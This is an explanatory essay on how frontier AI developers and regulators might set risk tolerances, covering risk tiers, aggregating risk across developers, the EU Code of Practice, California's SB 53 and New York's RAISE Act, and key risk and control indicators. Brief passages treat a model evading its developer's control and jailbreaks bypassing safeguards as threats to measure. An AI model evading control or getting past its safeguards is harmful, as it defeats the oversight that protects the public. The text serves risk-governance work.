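A developer that states its risk tolerance as a scenario doesn't have to estimate the damage in dollars, and specialists can judge the scenario from their own experience. An engineer who runs a power grid may have useful views about an attack on substations but not about the probability of $10 billion in damage. But vague wording can make the scenario's probability almost meaningless. "Damage" could mean an hour's blackout or the loss of equipment that takes a year to replace. "Enables" could cover any help at all,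 or only help without which the attack would have failed.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. For example, a threshold might describe an attack that cuts power to at least 100,000 people for at least a day, in which the attackers relied on the developer's model for a step they couldn't otherwise have completed. Two evaluators might still disagree about whether the attackers could have completed that step without the model, but they would be answering the same question.

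Adding detail to a scenario narrows what the limit covers, so that an attack on a water supply, for example, would no longer count. A company could meet a long list of narrow limits while the dangers it had not described grew. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise setting a stricter limit when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period, because it then covers a smaller share of the total risk.

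### Risk tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing risk into tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. If no safeguard can reduce a system's risk to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy it. The memo draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

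The memo illustrates how a tier can use both likelihood and severity. An 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm, but this example treats likelihood and severity separately. A developer that followed the definition literally would multiply the two and put activities A and B in the same tier.

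Risk tiers resemble Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, but those levels depend on what a model can do, whereas a risk tier also depends on the world around it. If a skilled terrorist group appeared, or someone published a new way to bypass safeguards, a released model could move up a tier without having changed. Caputo and colleagues want developers to reassess released models when this happens and add safeguards.

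The paper recommends numerical estimates where feasible, and calls hacking a good candidate because the field has established methods and incident reporting systems. For risks that are hard to quantify, it recommends tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as the lower ones. It recommends tiers based on capabilities only as a last resort.

Because estimates are uncertain, the memo adds a safety buffer below each boundary. Suppose the unacceptable tier starts at a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the developer's estimates could be too low by a factor of five. The developer would place a system in that tier once the estimated chance reached 0.2%. Caputo and colleagues want larger buffers in higher tiers, and stronger evidence before anyone reduces them.

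Tiers are easy to act on but coarse. If one tier runs from 0.1% to 1%, the risk can rise almost tenfold without triggering a new response. A developer can reduce this problem by using more, narrower tiers, but an uncertain estimate will then straddle two of them more often.

### Absolute limits

Raman and colleagues refuse to weigh the worst harms against benefits. "Intolerable risks are absolute," they write. A model would cross their proposed threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it were substantially more useful to someone with malicious aims than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. It would cross their threshold for hacking if it had enough expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. Neither threshold includes a probability.

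*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces such limits to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition instead of careful management.

The comparison is limited because those treaties prohibit actions. A government can comply with a landmine ban by not making or laying any mines. But almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so no release would meet a risk tolerance of zero. An absolute limit can work only if it prohibits either an action or a condition that someone can check.

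Ziosi and colleagues give an example from safety engineering: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An engineer can check a design for any single fault that would kill someone, without estimating how likely it is. The rule still leaves some risk, since two faults at once might kill people.

The thresholds that Raman and colleagues propose pass this test because they describe what a model can do. In that respect they are capability thresholds, and they have the usual problem that nobody can say how much risk they permit. The word "substantially" also leaves a judgement of degree unstated, since Raman and colleagues define it only as greater than detectable.

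They write that developers would ideally add an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood to these thresholds. They concede that a novice's access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of getting the materials, but they chose conservative thresholds because nobody has reliable estimates of such chances. They suggest a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert for a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) the developer will publish, since the developer can't withdraw the model later.

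The moral argument for an absolute limit is that some harms are too bad to accept for any benefit. The practical argument is that relying on bad estimates is worse than following a cautious rule. Only the practical argument weakens as estimates improve, so a developer that sets an absolute limit should say which argument it relies on. Others can then tell what evidence, if any, would justify changing the limit.

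### Adding up time and developers

A yearly limit that looks strict can permit a high risk over a longer period. If the yearly chance of an event is p, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, if p stays the same and the years are independent. At 10% a year, the chance of avoiding the event for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The example from Campos and colleagues would therefore permit about a 65% chance of at least one attack on critical infrastructure in a decade. To hold the ten-year chance to 10%, a developer would need a yearly limit of about 1.05%.

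The same formula gives the combined risk from several developers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies. If each of these companies had an independent 1% risk of a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 11%.

| Yearly risk from each developer | One developer, ten years | Twelve developers, one year | Twelve developers, ten years |
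|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 11% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11% |

To keep the combined risk at 1% a year, each of the twelve companies would have to stay below about 0.084%, or roughly 1 in 1,200. No company can ensure this alone, which is one reason the choice of number is partly a public matter. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all the companies, while most discussion of safety frameworks concerns one company at a time.

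The risks from different developers probably aren't independent. One method of bypassing safeguards may work on several companies' models, and one criminal group may try them all. If twelve developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 12% if no two can happen in the same year, and 1% if all twelve can only happen together. Dependence of this kind can therefore lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it also makes several in the same year more likely. The chance of two or more is about 0.6% if the risks are independent, compared with a 1% chance of all twelve if they can only happen together.

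### Splitting a risk budget

A developer can also start with a total risk and divide it. Suppose it accepts a 1% chance each year that its models will cause an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

| Source of risk | Share of the yearly budget |
|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.4% |
| Biological weapons | 0.2% |
| Loss of control of a model | 0.3% |
| Causes nobody has identified | 0.1% |
| Total | 1.0% |

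Adding the shares is slightly cautious, because it counts an event twice if a model both escapes control and hacks a power grid. The reserve in the fourth row is a guess, but leaving it out would mean assuming that the developer had identified every scenario.

The developer then has to decide whether it may move unused risk budget from one row to another. The US rules for rocket launches first prevented this and later allowed it. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and the pressure wave from an explosion, but later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other two hazards would have failed the old rule but would pass the new one.

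A combined limit is more flexible because it lets a company reduce whichever risk is cheapest to reduce. Caputo and colleagues describe a similar flexibility in the choice of safeguards, which they call a risk budget. A company that knew how far each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs could choose any combination that brings the total down to an acceptable level. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards in each tier, regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think this might work better while the science of safeguards is less developed, but they don't choose between the two approaches and call the choice partly political.

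Moving budget between rows is more dangerous for frontier AI than for rockets, because the estimates differ so much in quality. A developer might have decent evidence on hacking and little more than opinion on loss of control. If it could transfer budget freely, it could use an optimistic guess about loss of control to justify a real, measured increase in hacking risk. A sensible rule would allow transfers only from risks the developer has measured well. Separate limits for each row are cruder, but they prevent this problem.

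### Adding unlike harms

The rows of the budget above can be added together because each gives the chance of an event of the same minimum size. A developer could include other kinds of harm by deciding, for example, that either 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage counts as a catastrophe. It would still have to judge how lives compare with money, but only at that threshold. To add up expected harm instead, it would need an exchange rate that held for every number of deaths and every amount of damage.

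Severity scales offer a partial solution. Raman and colleagues recommend graded scales for different harms, with one band for up to 10 deaths, another for 11 to 100, and so on, alongside bands for financial loss. A developer can use such scales to compare harms but shouldn't add the grades, because two events at level 2 don't amount to one at level 4.

Harms to rights are harder still to include. Caputo and colleagues think that damage to fundamental rights may be inherently qualitative. Part of the difficulty is that many such harms are not unlikely events. If a model that screens job applicants disadvantages one ethnic group, it may do so every day, so a limit on the probability would not be useful. A developer could instead measure and limit the gap between groups.

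Such a limit makes discrimination measurable without converting it into deaths or money. Whether it should be traded off against them is a moral question. Someone who judges actions only by their total consequences may accept a small injustice to some people in return for a large reduction in deaths, but someone who believes in rights will reply that the applicants have a claim against unfair treatment that benefits to others do not cancel. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds tend to reflect the first view, because they focus on outcomes and general welfare.

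Regulators can also set different limits for different groups of people. US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets an upper level of 20 millisieverts a year for employees who work with radiation and 2 for other employees on the site. An AI developer could likewise set a stricter limit for bystanders than for customers who have agreed to test an experimental model.

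Most developers would be safest adding together only the probabilities of comparable catastrophes and setting separate limits for other risks. A model would have to meet every limit, so the developer could not use a low risk of biological attack to excuse discrimination against job applicants.

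## Who sets the tolerance

A developer can state a precise risk limit and still have a weak claim to choose it. For example, the company's directors agreed to the risk budget that allowed a 1% yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people, but they did so without the agreement of the people who might die. Most of those people may live in countries where the company has no office.

### Who bears the risk and who accepts it

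ISO defines risk tolerance as readiness to bear risk to achieve objectives. This works well when the organisation that takes a risk also suffers the loss. A retailer that opens a shop in a declining town, for example, is mostly risking its own money. The definition also mentions the readiness of an "interested party", which could include the public, but it doesn't specify whose readiness prevails when the organisation and an interested party differ.

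Risk-bearing capacity, an established method for setting risk criteria, makes the problem worse. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation works out how much risk it can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the method doesn't count any harm to outsiders beyond that amount.

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion. Releasing a model would earn it $1 billion a year and give its customers $2 billion of value beyond what they pay. The release also carries a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that does $500 billion of damage and bankrupts the company.

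| | The company | Everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Balance | Gain of $0.5 billion | Loss of $2 billion |

It would make sense for the company to release the model, even though people as a whole would be worse off. The mismatch can also make a company too cautious. Koessler and colleagues point out that many benefits of AI, such as basic scientific advances, may not show up in a developer's revenue. If the same release earned the company only $0.3 billion but gave other people $10 billion in cheaper medicines, the company would expect to lose money on a release that would leave people as a whole better off.

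Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. A single company's limit can then only be a share of that total. Society can't choose a number itself, so some institution has to choose one on its behalf.

### The developer

The developer knows most about its own models and how people use them, and it can state a limit without waiting for a law. It already has a tolerance, whether or not it has written one down. Campos and colleagues observe that a company that releases a model with certain safeguards has implicitly accepted the remaining risk, in a way that most outsiders can't discern. A written limit would at least let outsiders dispute it.

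Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to set and document their own tolerance, consult the public, and seek regulators' guidance where possible. A developer that departs significantly from other industries' norms should justify this, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. But in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

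A developer profits from a lax limit, which is the obvious objection to letting it set its own. Committing to a number in advance helps, but Koessler and colleagues warn that it also gives the developer more reason to produce a low estimate. A company with a limit of 1% and an estimate of 2% can meet the limit by halving its guess about how many criminals would try a certain attack, and an outsider would struggle to prove the new guess wrong. So if a developer sets its own limit, somebody else needs to check its estimates.

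### A regulator

Campos and colleagues think that, in principle, regulators should set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft failures. Koessler and colleagues agree, citing the view of risk researchers Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, particularly where a company's activities can harm people outside it.

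Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and that companies have to show they meet it. All nuclear operators in one country follow the same rules, so none can gain an advantage by choosing a looser limit.

Countries still set different limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency leaves the detailed limits to national authorities, and France's limit for reactor failure, 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, is ten times stricter than the American one. National limits suit reactors fairly well because most of the people at risk live nearby, though fallout can cross borders. They suit AI models less well because, as Koessler and colleagues note, developers provide their services globally and a cyberattack can hit almost any connected system. A country with a strict limit may therefore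 still suffer harm from a model released under a looser one.

A regulator's legitimacy also doesn't tell it which number to choose. Koessler and colleagues describe three methods that regulators have used:

- Some looked at the risks people already accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or the risks society accepts from a competing industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal in 1983.
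- Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries.
- A few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators estimated how much benefit aviation produces for each death, using company revenues to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping.

None of these transfers easily. Nuclear power could be compared with coal, which had a known death toll, but a general-purpose model has no single competitor like that. Revenue is a poor measure of what AI might contribute to science. Copying another regulator's limits is easy, but it also means adopting value judgements that the regulator made for its own reasons. The Dutch nuclear regulator, for example, limits the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000, and of one that kills 100 people to 1 in 10 million. The permitted chance falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold, which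 reflects a particular aversion to large accidents.

Regulators also lack information. Koessler and colleagues explain that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about society's weak points and about how many malicious actors there are, what they can do and what they want. Neither can estimate the risk well alone. A regulator could require developers to hand over their estimates and reasoning, but it would need the expertise to check them case by case, and perhaps to make its own.

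The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Commission, shows how hard this could be. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models published a statement alongside the rules, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They praised the office's early hiring but supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that its employees faced such constant deadlines that nobody had the job of following frontier developments.

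Waiting for a regulator also has drawbacks. Behrens and Özcan note that several high-risk industries adopted risk thresholds surprisingly late, often after an accident harmed the public. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. Governments may also want a lax limit if they hope their own companies will lead the industry.

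### Standards bodies and panels

A standards body can get companies, officials and researchers from many countries to agree on one text. This would make developers' limits easier to compare. It could also settle technical matters that a parliament would handle badly, such as the units for a limit and the period it should cover. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) tried this on a small scale with the expert meeting behind Caputo and colleagues' memo on risk tiers, but acknowledged that a complete standard would need further work.

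Consensus takes time, though. Nine years separated the first two editions of ISO 31000, and frontier AI has changed greatly in less time than that. Members of a standards committee are not elected, and the people with the knowledge and paid time to attend will often work for AI companies. A committee that needs broad agreement may also settle on a limit that every participant can already meet. These drawbacks matter more when a committee chooses how many deaths to risk than when it decides how to measure risk.

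Setting a risk tolerance depends largely on values. Koessler and colleagues list some of the judgements involved, including how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when risk estimates are poor. Expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to make these judgements for others, which is the best argument for asking a panel of ordinary people or one that represents several interests. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for both kinds of panel in setting risk acceptance criteria. US nuclear regulators set a precedent by consulting the public on their safety goals.

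A panel would face practical problems, however. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for systematically involving affected people remain limited or underused. Panel members would need to understand very small probabilities, and some of the evidence, such as details of biological weapons, would have to remain secret. Somebody would also have to choose the members. If the developer chooses them and can ignore their advice, the panel may only make a number the company had already chosen look more legitimate.

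A panel could be more useful if it chose between concrete options instead of naming a probability. For example, its members could choose between releasing a model to everyone now and releasing it only to vetted hospitals and laboratories for a year, using estimates of the deaths each plan might cause and prevent. Their choices would show roughly how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, and a regulator could turn this into a limit.

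The institutions can also divide the work. A developer could publish a provisional limit and its reasons, a panel could examine the value judgements, and a regulator could check the estimates and tighten the limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally define the thresholds, but companies should do so if regulators don't. Current rules leave most of the choice to companies.

### The EU Code of Practice

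The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A provider can show it meets these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's Safety and Security Chapter, signatories must state their "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and may develop, sell or use a model only if they determine its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, then reassess it.

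The criteria are normally risk tiers. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may also use the model's propensities (what it tends to do rather than can do), risk estimates, or other suitable metrics. Tiers can therefore rest on capabilities alone but not on risk estimates alone, which Caputo and colleagues would prefer where feasible. A signatory may use other criteria only when tiers don't suit a risk and the code does not list that risk by name.

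Elsewhere, the code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, and to take their analysis into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must also justify how their tiers, with a safety margin, keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. But the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", and the code doesn't define "acceptable". A developer could write that its tiers keep the risk of cyberattacks moderate and that it considers a moderate risk acceptable. The AI Office could object that the estimate wasn't made with the state-of-the-art methods the code requires, but it couldn't point to a limit that the developer had exceeded.

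The developer chooses the tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but says that setting the criteria in advance stops them adjusting their tolerance just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also praises the tiers as a form of pre-commitment.

The code's deadlines weaken this commitment. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. By then, the signatory may have a good idea of what the model can do. It can also revise the framework later, provided it records how and why. A developer could loosen a tier between one model and the next, although the AI Office would receive the unredacted new version within five business days and could ask about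 the change.

The code gives outsiders a small role. A signatory's framework must describe whether input from external actors, including governments, influences the decision to proceed, and if so, how. A developer could apparently comply by stating that such input has no influence. The code mentions expert panels and community consultations only as examples of ways to gather information. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and these estimates are more helpful to a regulator that is short of data.

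### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers a narrower set of harms. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a criminal closely directs therefore appears to fall outside the second category.

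The definition also sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model adds no catastrophic risk. This prevents at least one kind of risk creep, in which each company cites earlier models to justify the risks of its own.

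Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They can use several tiers of thresholds, and the law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or how much risk may remain below it. According to the bill's official digest, the framework must also describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This gives a developer a reason to discuss ISO 31000 but doesn't require it to follow the standard or adopt its vocabulary.

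*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The threat of fines could discourage developers from stating a tolerance. It is easier to prove that a company exceeded a limit of 0.5% than that it failed to take "appropriate" care, so a cautious lawyer might recommend the vaguer wording.

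Legislators knew they were choosing a modest law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. It also described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

New York has largely followed California. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* found that the two laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks. The points above about thresholds and standards should therefore apply in New York too.

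The states differ more in who will supervise developers. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office will be able to make rules. It might use this power to clarify what a framework must contain. Setting a numerical tolerance would be a much larger step for a law built on disclosure, although the New York State Legislature did call, in its stated intent, for developers to take due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

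The EU code and the two state laws all contain or depend on numbers, but none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | Legal force | Who sets the thresholds | What its main figures determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | The developer | Which models count: the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations |
| SB 53 | Binding | The developer | Which harms count: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
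| RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | The developer | The same harms as SB 53 |

On an F/N diagram, the state laws would fix the number of casualties but not the permitted frequency. A developer could set the frequency itself, starting with the law's definition of harm, but its existing framework may not cover the same events. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, addressed harm to thousands of people, so an incident that killed 200 could count as catastrophic under California law and still fall below the company's minimum.

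Numbers in law can also go out of date, as the EU's computing threshold shows. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

### Standards in preparation

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing a risk management standard, prEN 18228, to help companies meet Article 9 of the AI Act. It was still a draft in late 2025. Article 9 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those for particular sensitive uses. Koessler and colleagues quote the Act's requirement that the remaining risk of such a system "is judged to be acceptable", which doesn't specify who judges or by what measure. The standard may help a company that builds a recruitment tool on top of a general-purpose model,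 but it wouldn't set a limit for the model itself.

The Act deals with general-purpose models in separate articles. It requires the measures in the codes of practice for these models to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of their severity and probability, but it gives no figure for either.

Under the current editions of ISO 31000 (2018) and ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so even revised editions are unlikely to set a limit. A standards body that wanted to limit the risk from general-purpose models would probably have to write a separate document.

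An international standard could gain legal weight without a new law. Signatories to the EU code may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, and developers in California must explain how they incorporate such standards. If a standards committee agreed on a maximum probability of catastrophe, companies would have a reason to adopt it and regulators could measure them against it. But the chairs of the EU drafting group hope their chapter will be a starting point for global standards, and a standard that copied the chapter's acceptance criteria would let developers set that maximum themselves.

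## Turning the tolerance into capability and safeguard thresholds

Campos and colleagues translate a limit such as "no more than a 1% yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $500 million or more" into two kinds of measurement, so that engineers know what to test and when to delay a release. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well safeguards work, such as how often testers get past them. The developer sets a threshold for each, and if the model reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the KCI threshold.

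To pair the two thresholds, the developer needs a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how a capability leads to harm, with a probability or size for each step. In a simple hacking scenario, a criminal group tries to use the AI model, gets past its safeguards, breaks into a company with its help and causes damage. The safeguards affect whether the group gets the AI model's help, and the AI model's capability affects whether the break-in works. Because the risk model includes both effects, the developer can calculate how much better the safeguards must become to offset a more capable AI model.

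According to Campos and colleagues, any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. A developer that knows its tolerance and expects a certain level of capability can work out how strong its safeguards must be. Campos and colleagues think developers will often have to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's capability instead, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. An outsider can also use a risk model to calculate how much risk a developer has accepted from its capability threshold and safeguard requirement, even if the developer never stated a tolerance.

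Campos and colleagues illustrate the link with an example they call fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain level 3 on a published scale of security against theft, to keep the yearly risk of more than $500 million in damage below 1%. (The paper says "below $500M", presumably a slip for "above".) They concede that such links are hard to establish with current methods, which cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance.

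The rule in the example is also incomplete. Security against theft does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model, so the developer would need at least one more KCI.

### Indicators for safeguards

Campos and colleagues want KCIs for containment, deployment and what they call assurance processes. Containment KCIs measure how hard it is to steal a model or, if the model is an agent, how well the developer can confine it. Where no continuous measure exists, Campos and colleagues accept graded security levels only if outsiders have audited them.

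Deployment KCIs measure protection against misuse and accidents when people use the model. One candidate is the success rate of "jailbreaks" (methods of getting a model to do what its developer has forbidden) in a standard set of trials. Another is the number of jailbroken interactions each month after release. Both measures are incomplete, because testers don't know every method attackers will invent and the monthly count can include only the jailbreaks the company notices.

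Assurance KCIs become necessary once a model can cause serious harm, because the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability and must instead provide evidence that it won't cause the harm. Campos and colleagues suggest, for instance, measuring the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a certain standard. They say that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a process that gives strong assurance for large language models. Even a good score would be hard to use in a risk model, since it is unclear how much the chance of a disaster would fall if researchers understood 40% of a network instead of 20%.

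A KCI threshold lets a developer decide how much protection it needs before deciding how to provide it. If the safeguards must stop 90% of misuse attempts, the developer might train the model to refuse more requests, filter its answers, restrict access to vetted customers, or combine these measures.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's tolerance is a 1% yearly chance that its model causes a cyberattack costing $500 million or more. The calculation needs three quantities, all invented here:

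- A is the number of attempts a year to use the model for an attack on this scale.
- j is the share of those attempts that get past the safeguards.
- p is the added chance that an attempt succeeds because the attacker has the model's help.

The product A·j·p is the average number of additional successful attacks a year. If successes occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−A·j·p), which is close to A·j·p when A·j·p is small.

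If A is 50 and p is 0.002, or 1 in 500, then A·p is 0.1. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, the developer must keep A·j·p at or below about 0.01, so j can be at most about 10%. If a better model raises p to 0.01, A·p rises to 0.5 and j must fall to about 2%. If the developer released the better model with the old safeguards, with j still at 10%, the yearly risk would be 4.9%.

No test measures p directly, so the developer has to connect it to a test score, for instance by asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise an attacker's chances by a given amount. The table assumes the developer has done this. Its last column adds a 2% yearly chance that criminals steal the model at the start of the year, remove its safeguards and use the copy for all 50 attempts.

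| Score on hacking test | Added chance of success, p | Highest bypass rate, j, without theft | Highest bypass rate with a 2% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0002 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.002 | 10% | 8% |
| 80% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.4% | No rate is low enough |

Safeguards start to matter at a score of 20%. At that level the yearly risk is just under 1% even if safeguards block no attempts, and any further improvement in the model would push the risk over the limit. This gives the developer a reason to set its capability threshold there and gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

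The last column shows why a developer can't set its containment and deployment KCIs separately. At a score of 50%, the risk from theft uses up about a fifth of the tolerance. At 80% it uses up almost four-fifths, so the safeguards on the public product have to be much better. At 95% the risk from theft alone is about 1.8%, which no filter on the public product could offset, so the developer would have to improve its security first.

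Rules based on the table can also be too lenient for models that score just below a threshold. A developer might require a bypass rate of at most 10% from a score of 50%, and at most 2% from a score of 80%. A model that scored 79% would then have to meet only the 10% limit, although its risk would be nearly 5%. The requirement that starts at 50% should therefore be strict enough for the most capable model it covers, with a bypass rate of about 2%.

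### What the calculation assumes

The weakest input is probably p. If the true value could be five times lower or higher than 0.002, a 10% bypass rate means a yearly risk of anywhere from 0.2%, which is well within the tolerance, to 4.9%, which is almost five times the tolerance. A cautious developer would use the higher value of p and aim for a 2% bypass rate, which might be stricter than necessary.

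The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but one published jailbreak could let every attacker through. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening each year, and otherwise no attempt gets past the safeguards. The average bypass rate is still 10%, and the yearly risk estimated in advance is still about 1%. But if the jailbreak appears at the start of a year, the risk for that year rises to 9.5%. The developer therefore has to keep measuring its KCIs after release and act as soon as one deteriorates.

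A more serious error arises if the attackers who are best at bypassing safeguards are also best at using the model. Suppose experts make 5 of the 50 attempts, always bypass the safeguards and have a p of 0.01. Novices make the other 45, never bypass them and have a p of about 0.0011. The averages are the same as before, with j at 10% and p at 0.002, so the formula gives a risk of 1%. The actual risk is 4.9%, because only the experts, who have the higher p, get through. A developer should calculate A·j·p for each group and add the results.

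Developers' published thresholds often lack the information needed for this. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises them for not making clear whether they assume a novice or an expert attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that member companies' frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its highest threshold mentions an expert with ample resources.

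A is also unlikely to stay at 50, because a more capable model may attract more criminals and let each of them attack more companies. The developer would then have to raise A as well as p when it calculates the bypass rate for its next model.

### Choosing a test

A KRI is only as good as the test it relies on. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) look for tests that are directly relevant to the risk, that other researchers have replicated, and on which models can still improve. They exclude Cybench because the best models score about 93%. The fictional example's 60% threshold would no longer distinguish between those models.

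They prefer a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released that April, averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished the attack twice in ten attempts and Mythos Preview six times. A KRI based on average steps would rate those two models as equally dangerous, while one based on completed attacks would rate Mythos Preview as much more dangerous.

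Anterola and colleagues propose enhanced safeguards once a model's rate of completed attacks is distinguishable from zero. They fix the computing budget at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), because models do better with more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A threshold that doesn't specify the budget is therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

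The rule is meant to avoid acting on one lucky run, so it requires the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of completion rates that fit the results, to be above zero. But with the method chosen, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so a lucky run would still trigger the rule. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, for example, GPT-5.5's two successes in ten would not trigger the rule, because their lower end is about 3%, but Mythos Preview's six would, because theirs is about 26%.

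Like the worked example, their paper calculates how good the safeguards would have to be, but it limits the average yearly damage from all attacks instead of the chance of one large attack. On its central assumptions, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that cut it to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would cause. For a limit of $500 million, they would have to cut it to about 0.74%.

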